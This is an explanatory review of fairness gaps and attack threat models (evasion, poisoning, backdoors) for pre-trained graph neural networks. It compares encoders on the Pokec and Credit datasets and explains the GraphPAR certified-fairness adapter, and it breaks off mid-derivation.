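# Fairness and robustness risks of pre-trained graph neural networks, and the attacks that exploit them

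## How graph models are pre-trained and reused, and how unfairness and attacks are measured

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data made up of items, called nodes, and the links between them, such as accounts linked by payments, shoppers linked to products by purchases, or atoms linked by bonds. Companies use these models to catch fraud and recommend products, and researchers use them in drug discovery. Developers used to train one network per task, on labels for that task. Many now train a network once on unlabelled graphs and reuse it for a series of tasks, much as developers do with language models. This saves labels and training time, but any fault in the shared network can carry over to every task. Researchers have studied two such faults in particular. The predictions may favour one demographic group over another, and an attacker may be able to change them by altering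 the links, the text attached to the nodes, or the network itself.

### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join them. *Graph Learning* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists social networks, knowledge graphs and biological networks as examples. Each node usually has features, a row of numbers such as a person's age and number of posts. The whole graph can be stored in two tables. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, and the feature matrix X has one row per node.

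Most graph neural networks work by message passing. In each layer, every node gathers the vectors of its neighbours, merges them into one, and uses the result to update its own vector:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{UPDATE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\})\big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node v after layer k, and N(v) is the set of v's neighbours. A real layer also multiplies the vectors by a matrix of weights learned during training. The averaging matters most for what follows, and an example with four people shows how it works.

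In a graph neural network with k layers, each node's result draws on every node up to k steps away. Suppose Ana knows Ben and Cem, and Cem also knows Dia. Each has a single feature: Ana 1, Ben 4, Cem 7, Dia 13. Suppose also that each layer only averages each node with its neighbours. After one layer, Ana has (1 + 4 + 7) / 3 = 4, Ben has 2.5, Cem has 7 and Dia has 10. After a second layer, Ana has (4 + 2.5 + 7) / 3 = 4.5. This result depends partly on Dia's original 13, which reached Ana through Cem. If Dia had started at 1, Ana would have ended at about 3.2.

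Both risks appear in this arithmetic. If someone adds a false friendship between Ana and Dia, Ana's first-layer number rises from 4 to 6.25, even though Ana's own data hasn't changed.

A sensitive attribute is a group membership, such as gender, age, race or region, on which predictions should not depend. Deleting that column from X does not remove the information. *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the edges also encode the attribute when people mostly link to members of their own group. The paper measures this tendency of similar nodes to link, called homophily, as the share of edges that join two nodes with the same attribute value. At a share of 0.9, averaging over someone's friends comes close to averaging over that person's group, which partly cancels individual differences and preserves what the group has in common.

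### Pre-training without labels

Labels for graphs can be expensive. In biology and chemistry, a single label may need a laboratory experiment. Pre-training avoids this expense by training the network on a task whose answers are already in the graph. The result is a pre-trained encoder, a network that turns each node or each whole graph into a vector that later tasks can reuse.

Some pre-training tasks are predictive, meaning that the developer hides part of the graph and trains the network to restore it. *Graph Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main versions. In masked-feature training, the network must recover hidden node features from the surrounding graph, and in edge prediction, it must recover hidden links. With the four people above, the developer might hide the edge between Cem and Dia, then adjust the weights until their vectors look more like those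 of a linked pair than the vectors for Ben and Dia do.

Edge prediction is known to overrate closeness in the graph and underrate structural role. Two nodes can have the same role in distant parts of the graph, but a loss based on closeness does little to make their vectors similar. Edge prediction also looks risky for fairness, because if friendships form mostly within groups, group membership helps predict them, and the loss would reward an encoder for storing that information.

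Contrastive pre-training instead trains the network to tell pairs that belong together from pairs that do not. An early version for graphs is Deep Graph Infomax, or DGI, which Veličković, Fedus and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Graph Infomax*, built to avoid the fixation on closeness. Each training step begins with a corrupted copy of the graph. A simple corruption keeps the edges and deals the features out to the wrong nodes. The encoder computes node vectors $h_i$ for the real graph and $\tilde{h}_j$ for the corrupted one, and a readout function condenses the real vectors into one summary vector s. A second small network, the discriminator D, scores how well a node vector fits the summary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

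$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N+M}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log D(h_i, s) + \sum_{j=1}^{M}\log\big(1 - D(\tilde{h}_j, s)\big)\Big)$$

where N and M are the numbers of nodes in the two graphs. The loss falls when real nodes score near 1 and corrupted nodes near 0. To do well, each node's vector has to carry something about the graph as a whole.

GraphCL, by You, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Contrastive Learning with Augmentations*, compares whole graphs. It makes two altered views of each graph with random changes of four kinds: dropping nodes, adding or dropping edges, masking features, and cutting out a subgraph by a random walk. The default strength of each change is 0.2, so node dropping removes about a fifth of the nodes. The encoder, followed by a small projection network, turns the two views of graph n into vectors $z_{n,i}$ and $z_{n,j}$, and the loss for that graph is

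$$\ell_n = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_{n,i}, z_{n,j})/\tau)}{\sum_{n' \neq n} \exp(\text{sim}(z_{n,i}, z_{n',j})/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near from far. Minimising it pulls the two views of one graph together and pushes views of different graphs apart.

Most of the benefit here comes from the random changes. You et al. found that without them, contrastive pre-training often did worse than no pre-training at all. With the best pair of changes, accuracy rose by 2.10 points on NCI1, a set of molecules, and by 7.11 points on COLLAB, a set of social networks. Each kind of change rests on an assumption about what does not matter, and that assumption can be wrong. Altering edges helped on social networks but hurt on some molecules, probably because changing a bond produces a different molecule.

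Neither family of losses refers to a later task or to a protected group. Whatever the encoder stores about either is a by-product.

### Four ways to reuse an encoder

Adaptation means fitting the pre-trained encoder to a task. The most thorough method is fine-tuning, which continues training on the task's labels and updates all the weights. Fine-tuning is flexible but tends to overfit when there are few labels.

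Freezing a pre-trained encoder and training only a simple classifier on its output vectors is the least compute-intensive way to reuse it. Veličković and colleagues tested DGI this way, using logistic regression as the classifier. On Cora, a network of 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links, they trained the classifier on 140 labelled papers.

An adapter is a small trainable network that sits after the frozen encoder and changes the encoder's output vectors before a classifier uses them. Some designs put these modules inside the encoder's layers instead. Wang and colleagues describe one such design, AdapterGNN, in which each module reduces a vector to fewer dimensions, sets negative values to zero, and expands the result. Reducing the dimensions keeps the number of trainable weights small.

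A graph prompt changes what goes into the frozen encoder. The simplest kind is one trainable vector p that the user adds to the features of every node. If p were +2 in the four-person example, Ana's first-layer number would go from 4 to 6 with every weight unchanged. Richer versions build a different vector for each node as a weighted mix of a few basis vectors, attach trainable nodes to the graph, or act on the encoder's internal representations. The name comes from language models, but a graph prompt is a set of numbers found by training, which a person could not read. Like an attack on the input, a prompt changes a fixed model's output by altering what the model receives, and some attacks use prompts.

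### What a graph foundation model adds

A graph foundation model is a graph model pre-trained to serve many graph domains and tasks, whereas an ordinary pre-trained encoder may serve only one kind of graph. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) attributes the difficulty of building one to the fact that graphs, unlike text, have no shared vocabulary. Even two citation networks can have different features. Wang and colleagues note that Cora describes each paper with 1,433 keyword indicators, while Pubmed uses 500 word-frequency scores. An encoder built for one cannot accept the other's input until both are mapped into a common space.

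GFT, one example in current use, breaks graphs down into computation trees, the branching patterns along which messages reach a node, and learns a vocabulary of trees that recur across domains. *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests GFT and seven other models on 33 datasets. The standard recipe is to pre-train a model on unlabelled graphs from many domains, then adapt it lightly with a few labelled examples per class. Seven of the eight models can adapt through prompts and three through fine-tuning.

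GraphPFN, the other example, uses a newer design that came from work on data tables. Developers train such a model on many synthetic datasets until it can take a new, partly labelled dataset and predict the missing labels in one pass. Users can also fine-tune the model.

*A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction* (Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues, 2026) compares nine foundation models with carefully tuned ordinary graph networks on ten datasets from practical applications. Fine-tuned GraphPFN came first on all ten. The older designs that do not follow its approach did worse than the ordinary networks on every dataset, often by a wide margin. On hm-categories, GraphPFN reached 78.7% accuracy and the best ordinary network 73.5%, while SAMGPT, a foundation model from 2025, reached 14.6%. Platonov and colleagues also argue that the term "graph foundation model"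 has no settled meaning, because models under that name handle different graphs and different tasks. A safety flaw found in one foundation model may therefore be weak evidence of the same flaw in another. For node property prediction, practitioners would also have little reason to deploy some of the models that researchers study.

### Two measures of unfairness

Fairness research on graphs mostly uses two numbers, which Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning*, define for a yes-or-no prediction ŷ, a true label y and a sensitive attribute s with two values:

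$$\Delta SP = |P_0(\hat{y}=1) - P_1(\hat{y}=1)|$$

$$\Delta EO = |P_0(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1) - P_1(\hat{y}=1 \mid y=1)|$$

Here $P_0$ is a probability within the group with s = 0, and $P_1$ is one within the group with s = 1. ΔSP, the statistical parity gap, is the difference between the shares of the two groups that receive a positive prediction. ΔEO, the equal opportunity gap, is the same difference calculated only among people whose true label is positive. For example, a loan model might be applied to two invented groups of 100 applicants, with 50 people in each who would repay.

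| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Predicted to repay | 60 | 45 | ΔSP = 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 |
| Would in fact repay | 50 | 50 | |
| Would repay, and predicted to | 45 | 35 | ΔEO = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |

The two measures can disagree. Suppose that 60 people in group A and 45 in group B would repay, and that the model is right about everyone. ΔEO is then 0, but ΔSP is still 0.15 because the groups' true repayment rates differ. Whether that gap is unfair depends on why the rates differ, which no formula can determine.

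A fairness figure needs an accuracy figure beside it, because a model that predicts repayment for everyone has ΔSP = 0 and ΔEO = 0 but would be wrong about half the applicants in the example above. Small test sets also make fairness figures unreliable. With 50 true repayers per group, chance alone gives the difference between the two rates a standard error of about 0.08, so a drop in ΔEO from 0.05 to 0.03 on a test of that size is not evidence that a method is fairer.

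Both gaps measure group fairness. Luo and colleagues also describe individual fairness, which means that similar people get similar predictions, and structural fairness, which means that nodes with few links get predictions as good as those for nodes with many. A model can do well on one kind of fairness and badly on another. Structural gaps can be large. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark, found that GFT was 14.6 points more accurate on the best-connected fifth of nodes in WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, than on the least-connected fifth.

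### Three kinds of attack and where they enter

An attack result is hard to interpret without its threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) classifies attacks along these lines. The attacker may want to make the model misclassify one particular node or to degrade its overall performance. The attacker knows the model's weights in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack. Black-box attackers often train a stand-in model, attack that, and rely on the same attack working on the target model.

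An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model. Adding the false edge between Ana and Dia at prediction time is an example. A poisoning attack alters the model's training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On a graph, the trigger may be a single unusual node or a small subgraph. In the classic method, the attacker attaches the trigger to some training nodes and relabels them with a chosen class, so that the trained model gives that class to anything that carries the trigger.

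On graphs, a single attack can be both evasion and poisoning. In many applications, the nodes that need predictions are in the same graph that the developer trains on, so one false edge corrupts both the training data and the test input.

With a reused model the attacker has more places to choose from.

| Point of entry | What the attacker does | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Plants altered graphs where a developer will collect them | Poisoning, or a backdoor if the graphs carry a trigger |
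| Released weights | Publishes or tampers with an encoder that others download | Backdoor |
| Prompt | Supplies or corrupts the trained prompt | Backdoor |
| Input graph | Adds edges, changes features or injects nodes | Evasion; also where a trigger goes in |
| Text | Rewrites the descriptions attached to nodes | Evasion, or poisoning if it happens before training |

Dai and colleagues consider node injection more practical than changing existing links because it is easier to carry out. On a shopping site, an attacker can easily open fake accounts, but changing the links between other people's accounts would require breaking into those accounts or the servers.

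Researchers limit how much an attacker may change with a perturbation budget. Dai and colleagues write it as $\|\hat{A} - A\| + \|\hat{X} - X\| \leq \Delta$, which means the changes to the edges plus the changes to the features may not exceed Δ. Studies often state the budget as a share of the edges. It is an imperfect proxy for stealth. Five per cent of Cora's edges is about 271, but the average paper in Cora has only four links, so an attacker who wants one paper misclassified can outnumber its genuine neighbours with five false ones.

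The number of edges changed is a poor guide to the damage, because much depends on which edges they are. When Guo and colleagues deleted half of all edges at random, a graph attention network lost only 1.5 points of accuracy on average across four datasets. Networks of this common type weight some neighbours more than others. The result suggests that the model tolerates randomly missing edges, but the test didn't cover an attacker who chooses the edges. Guo and colleagues also expressly excluded adaptive attackers, who know the defence and optimise against it.

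One measure of an attack's success is relative accuracy loss, the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes. A fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 20 points, or 25% in relative terms. Comparing this figure across datasets can mislead because its practical maximum depends on the number of classes. An attack that reduces a model from 80% accuracy to random guessing causes a relative loss of 37.5% with two equally common classes, but about 82% with seven.

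The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. Like the fairness gaps, this rate can look perfect for a broken model, since one that gives every node the chosen label scores 100%. A convincing backdoor also keeps the model accurate on clean inputs, or the victim would notice and discard the model. The test should leave out nodes that already belong to the chosen class, since they count as successes even when the trigger does nothing.

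### What reuse changes

Dai and colleagues note that developers often share pre-trained models with third parties, who build their own applications on them. Knowledge and control are then split between people who may never meet.

Self-supervised pre-training uses no labels, so an attacker cannot use the classic backdoor, which depends on relabelling training examples. Someone who tampers with a released encoder also may not know whether a bank will later use it to score borrowers or a retailer to sort products, and so cannot choose a target class in advance. The attacker has to manipulate the encoder's output vectors instead, for instance by making every input that contains the trigger produce the same vector, and hope that the later classifier treats that vector consistently. But one corrupted encoder may affect many victims who have never seen its training data.

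During pre-training, a developer who wants a fair model has no ΔSP to reduce, because there are no predictions yet, and ΔEO is undefined without task labels. The developer also doesn't know which attribute will matter later. A lender may need to guard against age bias and an employer against gender bias, while a recommender of children's books has good reason to use age. Removing every attribute that might be sensitive would also remove much of the information that later tasks need. Luo and colleagues point out that users often decline to disclose such attributes, so the developer may have no record of them.

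Fairness remedies are also divided between the person who pre-trains the encoder and the person who uses it downstream. Chen and colleagues sort fairness methods by whether they clean the data before training, change the training objective, or correct the resulting vectors afterwards. The first two fall to whoever pre-trains the encoder, who does not know the downstream task. The downstream user knows the task and usually the sensitive attribute, but receives a finished encoder and can change only its inputs, its outputs or, with the extra work of fine-tuning, its weights.

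## Do pre-trained encoders pass on group bias? The Pokec and Credit measurements

Unfairness in a shared encoder would matter most if pre-training made predictions less fair than training a separate network on each task's labels. *Endowing Pre-trained Graph Models with Provable Fairness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) made the first direct comparison and concluded that pre-trained graph models are less fair. Its results weakly support that conclusion on two social networks and contradict it on a credit graph.

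### Three encoders against an ordinary network

The ordinary network was a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard model that averages each node with its neighbours, and it learned from the task's labels throughout. Zhang and colleagues compared it with three pre-trained encoders that had the same architecture, and fitted these to the task without any fairness correction. DGI uses the contrastive method described earlier, and EdgePred uses the edge-prediction method. GCA is a contrastive method that compares two randomly altered views of the graph and tends to leave the more important edges and features unchanged.

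The nodes in all four test graphs are people. Pokec_z and Pokec_n each hold about 67,000 users of Pokec, a Slovak social network, from different regions. The task is to predict a user's field of work, and the sensitive attribute is region. Credit has 30,000 people, with edges between those who have similar spending and payment habits, and its sensitive attribute is age. The paper describes the Credit label both as future default and as whether a person's default payment method is a credit card. Income has 14,821 people, a label for earning more than $50,000, and race as the sensitive attribute.

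The table gives the gaps in percentage points. Each is the mean of five runs with different random seeds, followed by the standard deviation.

| Graph and gap | GCN | DGI | EdgePred | GCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, ΔSP | 13.28 ± 0.15 | 7.87 ± 2.22 | 7.89 ± 2.28 | 8.56 ± 0.97 |
| Credit, ΔEO | 12.66 ± 0.24 | 6.51 ± 2.79 | 6.67 ± 2.42 | 6.21 ± 0.90 |
| Pokec_z, ΔSP | 5.51 ± 0.67 | 4.69 ± 1.95 | 6.00 ± 3.04 | 7.68 ± 2.19 |
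| Pokec_z, ΔEO | 4.57 ± 0.29 | 3.03 ± 1.34 | 3.95 ± 2.52 | 4.82 ± 1.43 |
| Pokec_n, ΔSP | 3.19 ± 0.86 | 3.58 ± 3.09 | 2.48 ± 0.86 | 2.90 ± 2.61 |
| Pokec_n, ΔEO | 2.93 ± 0.95 | 4.99 ± 3.68 | 5.29 ± 2.71 | 3.23 ± 1.05 |
| Income, ΔSP | 29.73 ± 1.43 | 23.07 ± 5.81 | 29.73 ± 3.19 | 21.52 ± 6.25 |
| Income, ΔEO | 33.54 ± 3.43 | 30.26 ± 7.59 | 35.79 ± 7.83 | 27.73 ± 9.08 |

Zhang and colleagues base their claim on the two Pokec graphs, where seven of the twelve gaps for pre-trained encoders are larger than the GCN's and five are smaller. The most consistent sign of harm is on Pokec_n, where all three encoders have a larger ΔEO than the GCN. But the runs vary a great deal, and none of the seven differences is significant at the usual 5% level. The largest excess in ΔSP, GCA's 7.68 against the GCN's 5.51 on Pokec_z, is about 2.1 standard errors, and with only five runs per model it would have to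 be about 2.6 to be significant.

On Credit, all three encoders have much smaller gaps than the GCN, and the differences in ΔSP are at least five standard errors. EdgePred gives the cleanest comparison because its accuracy is almost the same as the GCN's (69.66% against 69.73%), so lower accuracy does not explain its smaller gaps. DGI and GCA are more than five percentage points more accurate than the GCN. On Income, no encoder has a larger ΔSP than the GCN, though EdgePred has a slightly larger ΔEO.

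The table shows that pre-trained encoders lead to unequal predictions, but not that they are generally worse than a network trained on labels. The gaps on Credit may be smaller for pre-trained encoders because a GCN trained on labels can shape its whole encoder around whatever predicts them, including age, whereas what a pre-trained encoder stores is already set. The experiment can't confirm this. The smaller gaps don't make the Credit encoders fair either, since a gap of eight points isn't small. *FairProp* (2026), which develops a way to limit bias during message passing, cautions that even a small measured disparity doesn't guarantee that a deployed system is equitable.

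The choice of baseline affects the comparison at least as much as the choice of encoder. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a ΔSP for a GCN of 10.4 on Pokec-z and 14.7 on Pokec-n, where Zhang and colleagues measured 5.51 and 3.19. Against the benchmark's figures, every pre-trained encoder in the table would look fairer than the ordinary GCN. Differences in tuning, data splits or the choice of sensitive attribute could explain the mismatch. Datasets with the same name may also differ. Zhang and colleagues' Credit graph has 1,436,858 edges, while the benchmark's has 200,526.

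### How group membership gets into the vectors

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the encoders' vectors reveal the sensitive attribute. They split the node vectors into a training set and a test set, and trained a classifier to predict each person's group from the vector alone. They then subtracted the average vector of one group from that of the other:

$$\alpha = \bar{h}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{h}_{\text{neg}}$$

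This gives the direction in which the two groups differ. Finally, they shifted every test vector by t times α and reran the classifier.

The classifier was most accurate on unshifted vectors, and its accuracy fell to 50% as the shift grew. A large shift makes everyone look like a member of one group, so the classifier is right only about people who belong to that group. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with 100 random vectors of the same length at each of three angles to α. Accuracy changed less at wider angles.

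Group membership can therefore be read from the vectors, and much of that information lies along a single direction, α. GraphPAR, the repair that the same paper proposes, relies on this. But the test did not include the GCN's vectors or the raw features, so it can't show that pre-training stores more about the group than ordinary training does. Group membership also need not affect the predictions. A later classifier might give α no weight, or it might give it a large weight if the groups differ in their labels.

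Even without the attribute column, averaging over neighbours can rebuild this information from weak hints. Suppose some other feature, such as a hobby, is slightly more common in one group. Code the groups as s = +1 and s = −1, and write the hint as x = μs plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Now take a person with k neighbours, of whom a share h belong to the same group. The average hint among those neighbours has an expected value of μ(2h − 1)s, and averaging reduces the noise to about σ/√k. The ratio of signal to noise, which was μ/σ for one person's own record, becomes roughly

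$$(2h-1)\sqrt{k}\;\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

With 16 neighbours and h = 0.9, the ratio is multiplied by 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If the hint in a person's own record identifies their group correctly 60% of the time, the average of the hints in their neighbours' records does so about 79% of the time. At h = 0.5 the factor is zero, so averaging removes the hint.

This arithmetic holds for any message-passing network, pre-trained or not. It explains why the vectors carry group membership but gives no reason to expect more group information from a pre-trained encoder. The pre-training loss might add some, most likely when the task is edge prediction, but the Pokec results show no clear sign of this. EdgePred has the largest ΔEO but also the smallest ΔSP on Pokec_n, and on Pokec_z it ranks between the other two encoders on both measures.

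Dong and colleagues' benchmark includes DeepWalk, an older method that builds node vectors from random walks along the edges and never uses the features. Its ΔSP was still 5.49 on Pokec-z and 5.90 on Pokec-n, so the edges alone were enough to make predictions differ between groups. Both figures are well below the GCN's in the same benchmark. DeepWalk learns without task labels, so this is a second instance of label-free vectors leading to smaller parity gaps than supervised training. The comparison is loose, because DeepWalk is not a graph neural network and it separated the classes less well than the GCN on Pokec-n.

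Homophily is also only part of what makes a graph's structure unfair. In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) studied link prediction, where a model recommends ten new connections to each person. They generated 1,024 artificial graphs for each of three settings, based on political blogs, Facebook friendships and scientific co-authorship, and varied group sizes and homophily separately. Even with homophily held constant, fairness depended strongly on other structural features. For example, two groups can have the same average number of links while information reaches one of them much less easily. An auditor who checks only how segregated a graph is could therefore miss a source of bias. The study did not test pre-trained encoders, so it is unknown how much of this bias they would absorb.

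### Poorly connected nodes and loosely knit communities

Some of the best evidence on pre-training concerns groups defined by graph structure, such as nodes with few links. These groups can overlap with demographic ones. If newcomers or members of a minority have fewer links, a model that does badly on poorly connected nodes will also do badly on those people.

Contrastive pre-training at first seemed to reduce bias between nodes with few links and nodes with many. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Structural Fairness in Graph Contrastive Learning*, compared DGI and GraphCL with a GCN on citation and shopping graphs. They grouped nodes by number of links, computed each group's average accuracy, and used the variance of these averages as their measure of bias. On Cora the variance was 1.70 for the GCN, 0.67 for DGI and 0.59 for GraphCL. The paper gives these variances as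 percentages, so the standard deviations are about 13 percentage points for the GCN and 8 for the other two.

The advantage was slight on the other graphs. On Citeseer, another citation network, the variance was 1.85 for the GCN, 1.71 for DGI and 1.80 for GraphCL. On Photo, a graph of Amazon products, it was 0.28 for the GCN and 0.27 for DGI. The measure is noisy because it weights each link count equally, however few nodes have that count. The test set had 1,000 nodes with fewer than 50 links each, and few papers in Cora have many links, so many of the averages must be based on only a few papers. In the initial comparison, the researchers also chose the models' settings by performance on the test set, which makes the results less reliable.

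Their explanation is that the random changes in contrastive training can give a poorly connected node extra links within its own community. The loss pulls the node's two views together, which draws its vector towards the centre of the community and away from the border, where mistakes are likely. They support this with a theorem. If the community centres are far enough apart, the share of nodes that end up nearest the wrong centre is at most

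$$(1-\alpha) + R_\varepsilon$$

Here α (unrelated to the direction α above) is the share of each community that forms a compact core after the graph is altered, and $R_\varepsilon$ is the share of nodes whose views remain more than ε apart. Contrastive training directly reduces $R_\varepsilon$. The theorem assumes a one-layer network and bounds the error over all nodes together, so it supports the account of poorly connected nodes only indirectly. It also applies poorly to DGI, which does not align two views of each node.

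A later experiment in *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* (Hu, Bo and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. It tested GRACE, a contrastive method that treats two altered views of a node as a match and all other nodes as mismatches. The experiment measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall. On Pubmed, GRACE scored 2.6 to 6.5 points lower than a graph attention network for nodes with one to five links. For the largest group, 483 nodes with a single link, GRACE scored 80.2 and the graph attention network scored 83.6. GRACE scored slightly higher for nodes with six or seven links, but these gains mean little because the groups had only 28 and 14 nodes.

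GRACE had done well in the 2022 study, with a variance of 0.70 on Cora. The two results don't strictly conflict, since they come from different graphs and use different baselines, but they mean a developer can't count on contrastive pre-training to protect poorly connected nodes. Hu and colleagues also tested two contrastive methods that beat the attention network at every number of links from one to seven. Both methods use task labels to decide which nodes belong together, though, and someone who pre-trains a general-purpose encoder doesn't have those labels.

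Accuracy can also be uneven across classes of nodes. In *Understanding Community Bias Amplification in Graph Representation Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared GGD, a contrastive method, with a plain neural network that reads only the features. On Cora and Citeseer, GGD was much more accurate overall, but its accuracy varied more from class to class. They call this community bias amplification and trace it to how tightly the members of each class link to one another.

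Repeated averaging makes the vectors in a connected group more alike, and it does so faster where the links are dense. For a community c that has few links to the rest of the graph, the team derives the approximate bound

$$d\big(H_c^{(l+1)}\big) \lesssim \omega\,\lambda_c\, d\big(H_c^{(l)}\big)$$

where d measures how far the community's vectors are from collapsing onto a single line, ω is a limit on the layer's weights, and $\lambda_c$ is a number that is smaller for densely linked communities. Take ω = 1, with $\lambda_c$ = 0.5 for a dense community and 0.9 for a sparse one. After two layers, the bound is 0.25 of the original spread for the dense community and 0.81 for the sparse one. For two bell-shaped classes, the researchers then show that the more the spreads differ, the more unequal the two error rates become, even with the best possible classifier.

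They also measured the spread of each class's vectors. On Cora, the standard deviation of this spread across classes was about 8% of the mean for DGI, 17% for GGD and 37% for CCA-SSG, another contrastive method. On Citeseer, it was under 7% for CCA-SSG. How much the spread varies between classes thus depends on both the method and the graph.

The comparison with a features-only network does not show what causes the amplification. GGD differs from that network in both message passing and pre-training, and the derivation concerns only message passing. A GCN trained on labels might amplify the differences just as much. The classes are also research topics, not groups of people. The same reasoning would apply to two demographic groups that differed as much in how densely their members link, but the experiment did not test that.

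### From one graph to another

In each of these tests of label-free training, the encoder learned from the same graph that later supplied the test nodes. In the Credit experiment, for example, the pre-training graph already included the people whose labels the model had to predict. This design can show whether one training method leads to larger gaps than another, but not whether an encoder trained on one biased graph makes predictions on a different graph less fair, which is the main worry about reuse. To test that, researchers could pre-train the same encoder on two versions of a source graph, one more segregated than the other, and compare the gaps on a single target graph.

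Graph foundation models make the question pressing because they are meant to be reused across graphs. The closest evidence comes from a benchmark by Guo and colleagues, which also reports disparities between demographic groups. It covers five foundation models, including GFT and LLaGA (which connects a graph to a language model), all trained on the same nine graphs. The full benchmark uses 25 graphs with text attached to their nodes or edges. The researchers found that foundation models did well on particular aspects of safety but were not safer overall.

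However, a gap on a target graph may come from that graph's own links and labels. Every pre-trained model in the benchmark learned from the same nine graphs, so we can't tell from the results what came from pre-training and what came from adaptation. We can't isolate the effect of text either, because even the ordinary GCN used node features from a language model. The 25 graphs come from academic, shopping, web, knowledge, recommendation and molecular data, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for Pokec or Credit. The claim that foundation models carry group bias from one graph to another is still an inference from experiments on single graphs and from how message passing works.

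Surveys of the field mostly treat group bias as future work. Wang and colleagues' survey of graph foundation models says researchers still need to study fair decision-making, and *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs* (2025) reported that nobody had yet applied language models to fairness-aware graph networks. *Graph2text or Graph2token* (2025), however, predicts that language models will make graph learning fairer through well-chosen prompts, without complex changes to the algorithm. It bases this on how language models handle social and gender-related questions, which is weak evidence about graphs because bias can also enter through the links.

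Profile text can also reveal a user's group after the developer has deleted the attribute column, because a model could infer it from details such as a first name, home town or graduation year. *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs* suggests using a language model to rewrite such text so that it no longer reveals the attribute. A model could still infer the group from the user's friends.

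## An adapter with a fairness certificate: GraphPAR

Most fairness methods for graph networks remove bias while training the network's weights. FairGNN, for example, trains the network against a second model that is trained to predict the sensitive attribute, and NIFTY trains it to produce similar vectors for the real graph and for counterfactual versions of it. That works for a network used for one task, but a bank that used one encoder for both lending and hiring would have to retrain and store a separate copy for each task's sensitive attribute. *One Fits All* (2024) aims instead for a single graph network that is fair for various sensitive attributes.

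Zhang and colleagues' proposed fix, GraphPAR, leaves the encoder frozen and trains a separate adapter for each task, so the lending adapter can target age and the hiring adapter can target gender. The adapter compresses each node vector to half its length, then expands it again. It has 91% fewer trainable weights than the encoder.

### Shifted copies and two ways to train on them

GraphPAR starts from α, the difference between the two groups' average vectors. For a person with vector h, it considers every copy of h shifted along α by up to a chosen limit ε:

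$$S = \{h + t\alpha : |t| \le \varepsilon\}$$

Suppose the two groups' averages are (4, 1) and (2, 1), so that α = (2, 0). With ε = 0.5, a person at (2.5, 3) gets copies on the line from (1.5, 3) to (3.5, 3). A shift of t = 1 would move one group's average to the other's, so the default limit of 0.5 covers half that distance.

The aim is an adapter g and a classifier d that give the same answer for every copy. Zhang and colleagues train them in two ways. RandAT draws k random shifts for each labelled person i and asks for the person's true label $y_i$ every time:

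$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RandAT}} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ell\big(d(g(h_i + t_j\alpha)),\, y_i\big)\Big], \quad t_j \sim \text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$$

Here ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions. Training on the copies is ordinary data augmentation, and nothing in the loss makes the adapter map them close together.

MinMax does that directly. It searches for the copy whose adapted vector lies furthest from the original's and penalises the distance:

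$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MinMax}} = \lambda \max_{h' \in S_i} \|g(h_i) - g(h')\|_2 + \ell\big(d(g(h_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

The copies all lie on one short line, so a random sample of about 20 points is usually enough to come near the worst case. The second term is needed because an adapter could reduce the first to zero by mapping every node to the same vector. The constant λ balances the two terms and must be tuned. Zhang and colleagues' published commands for DGI set it to 0.1 on Credit and Pokec_n but 0.8 on Pokec_z.

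### How the certificate works

Training on sampled shifts doesn't prove that the prediction stays the same at every point on the line. To check this, GraphPAR uses a two-part proof from *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021), which developed it for photographs of faces. The first part bounds how far the adapter's output can move when h moves along the line. The second finds how far the output must move before the classifier's prediction could change. If the first distance is smaller, no shift within the limit can change the prediction.

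The bound on the adapter comes from center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein (2021) designed for networks whose output is more than a class label. It replaces the adapter with a smoothed version. To compute the smoothed output for h, the user adds random noise to many copies of h, runs the adapter on each copy, and takes the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the outputs.

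Let R be the radius of a ball around the smoothed output for h, large enough to also hold more than half of the noisy outputs for every shifted copy h′. The smallest ball that holds half of the outputs for h′ then has a radius of at most R. The first ball holds more than half of those outputs and the second holds at least half, so the two share a point. That point is within R of both centres, so the centres are at most 2R apart.

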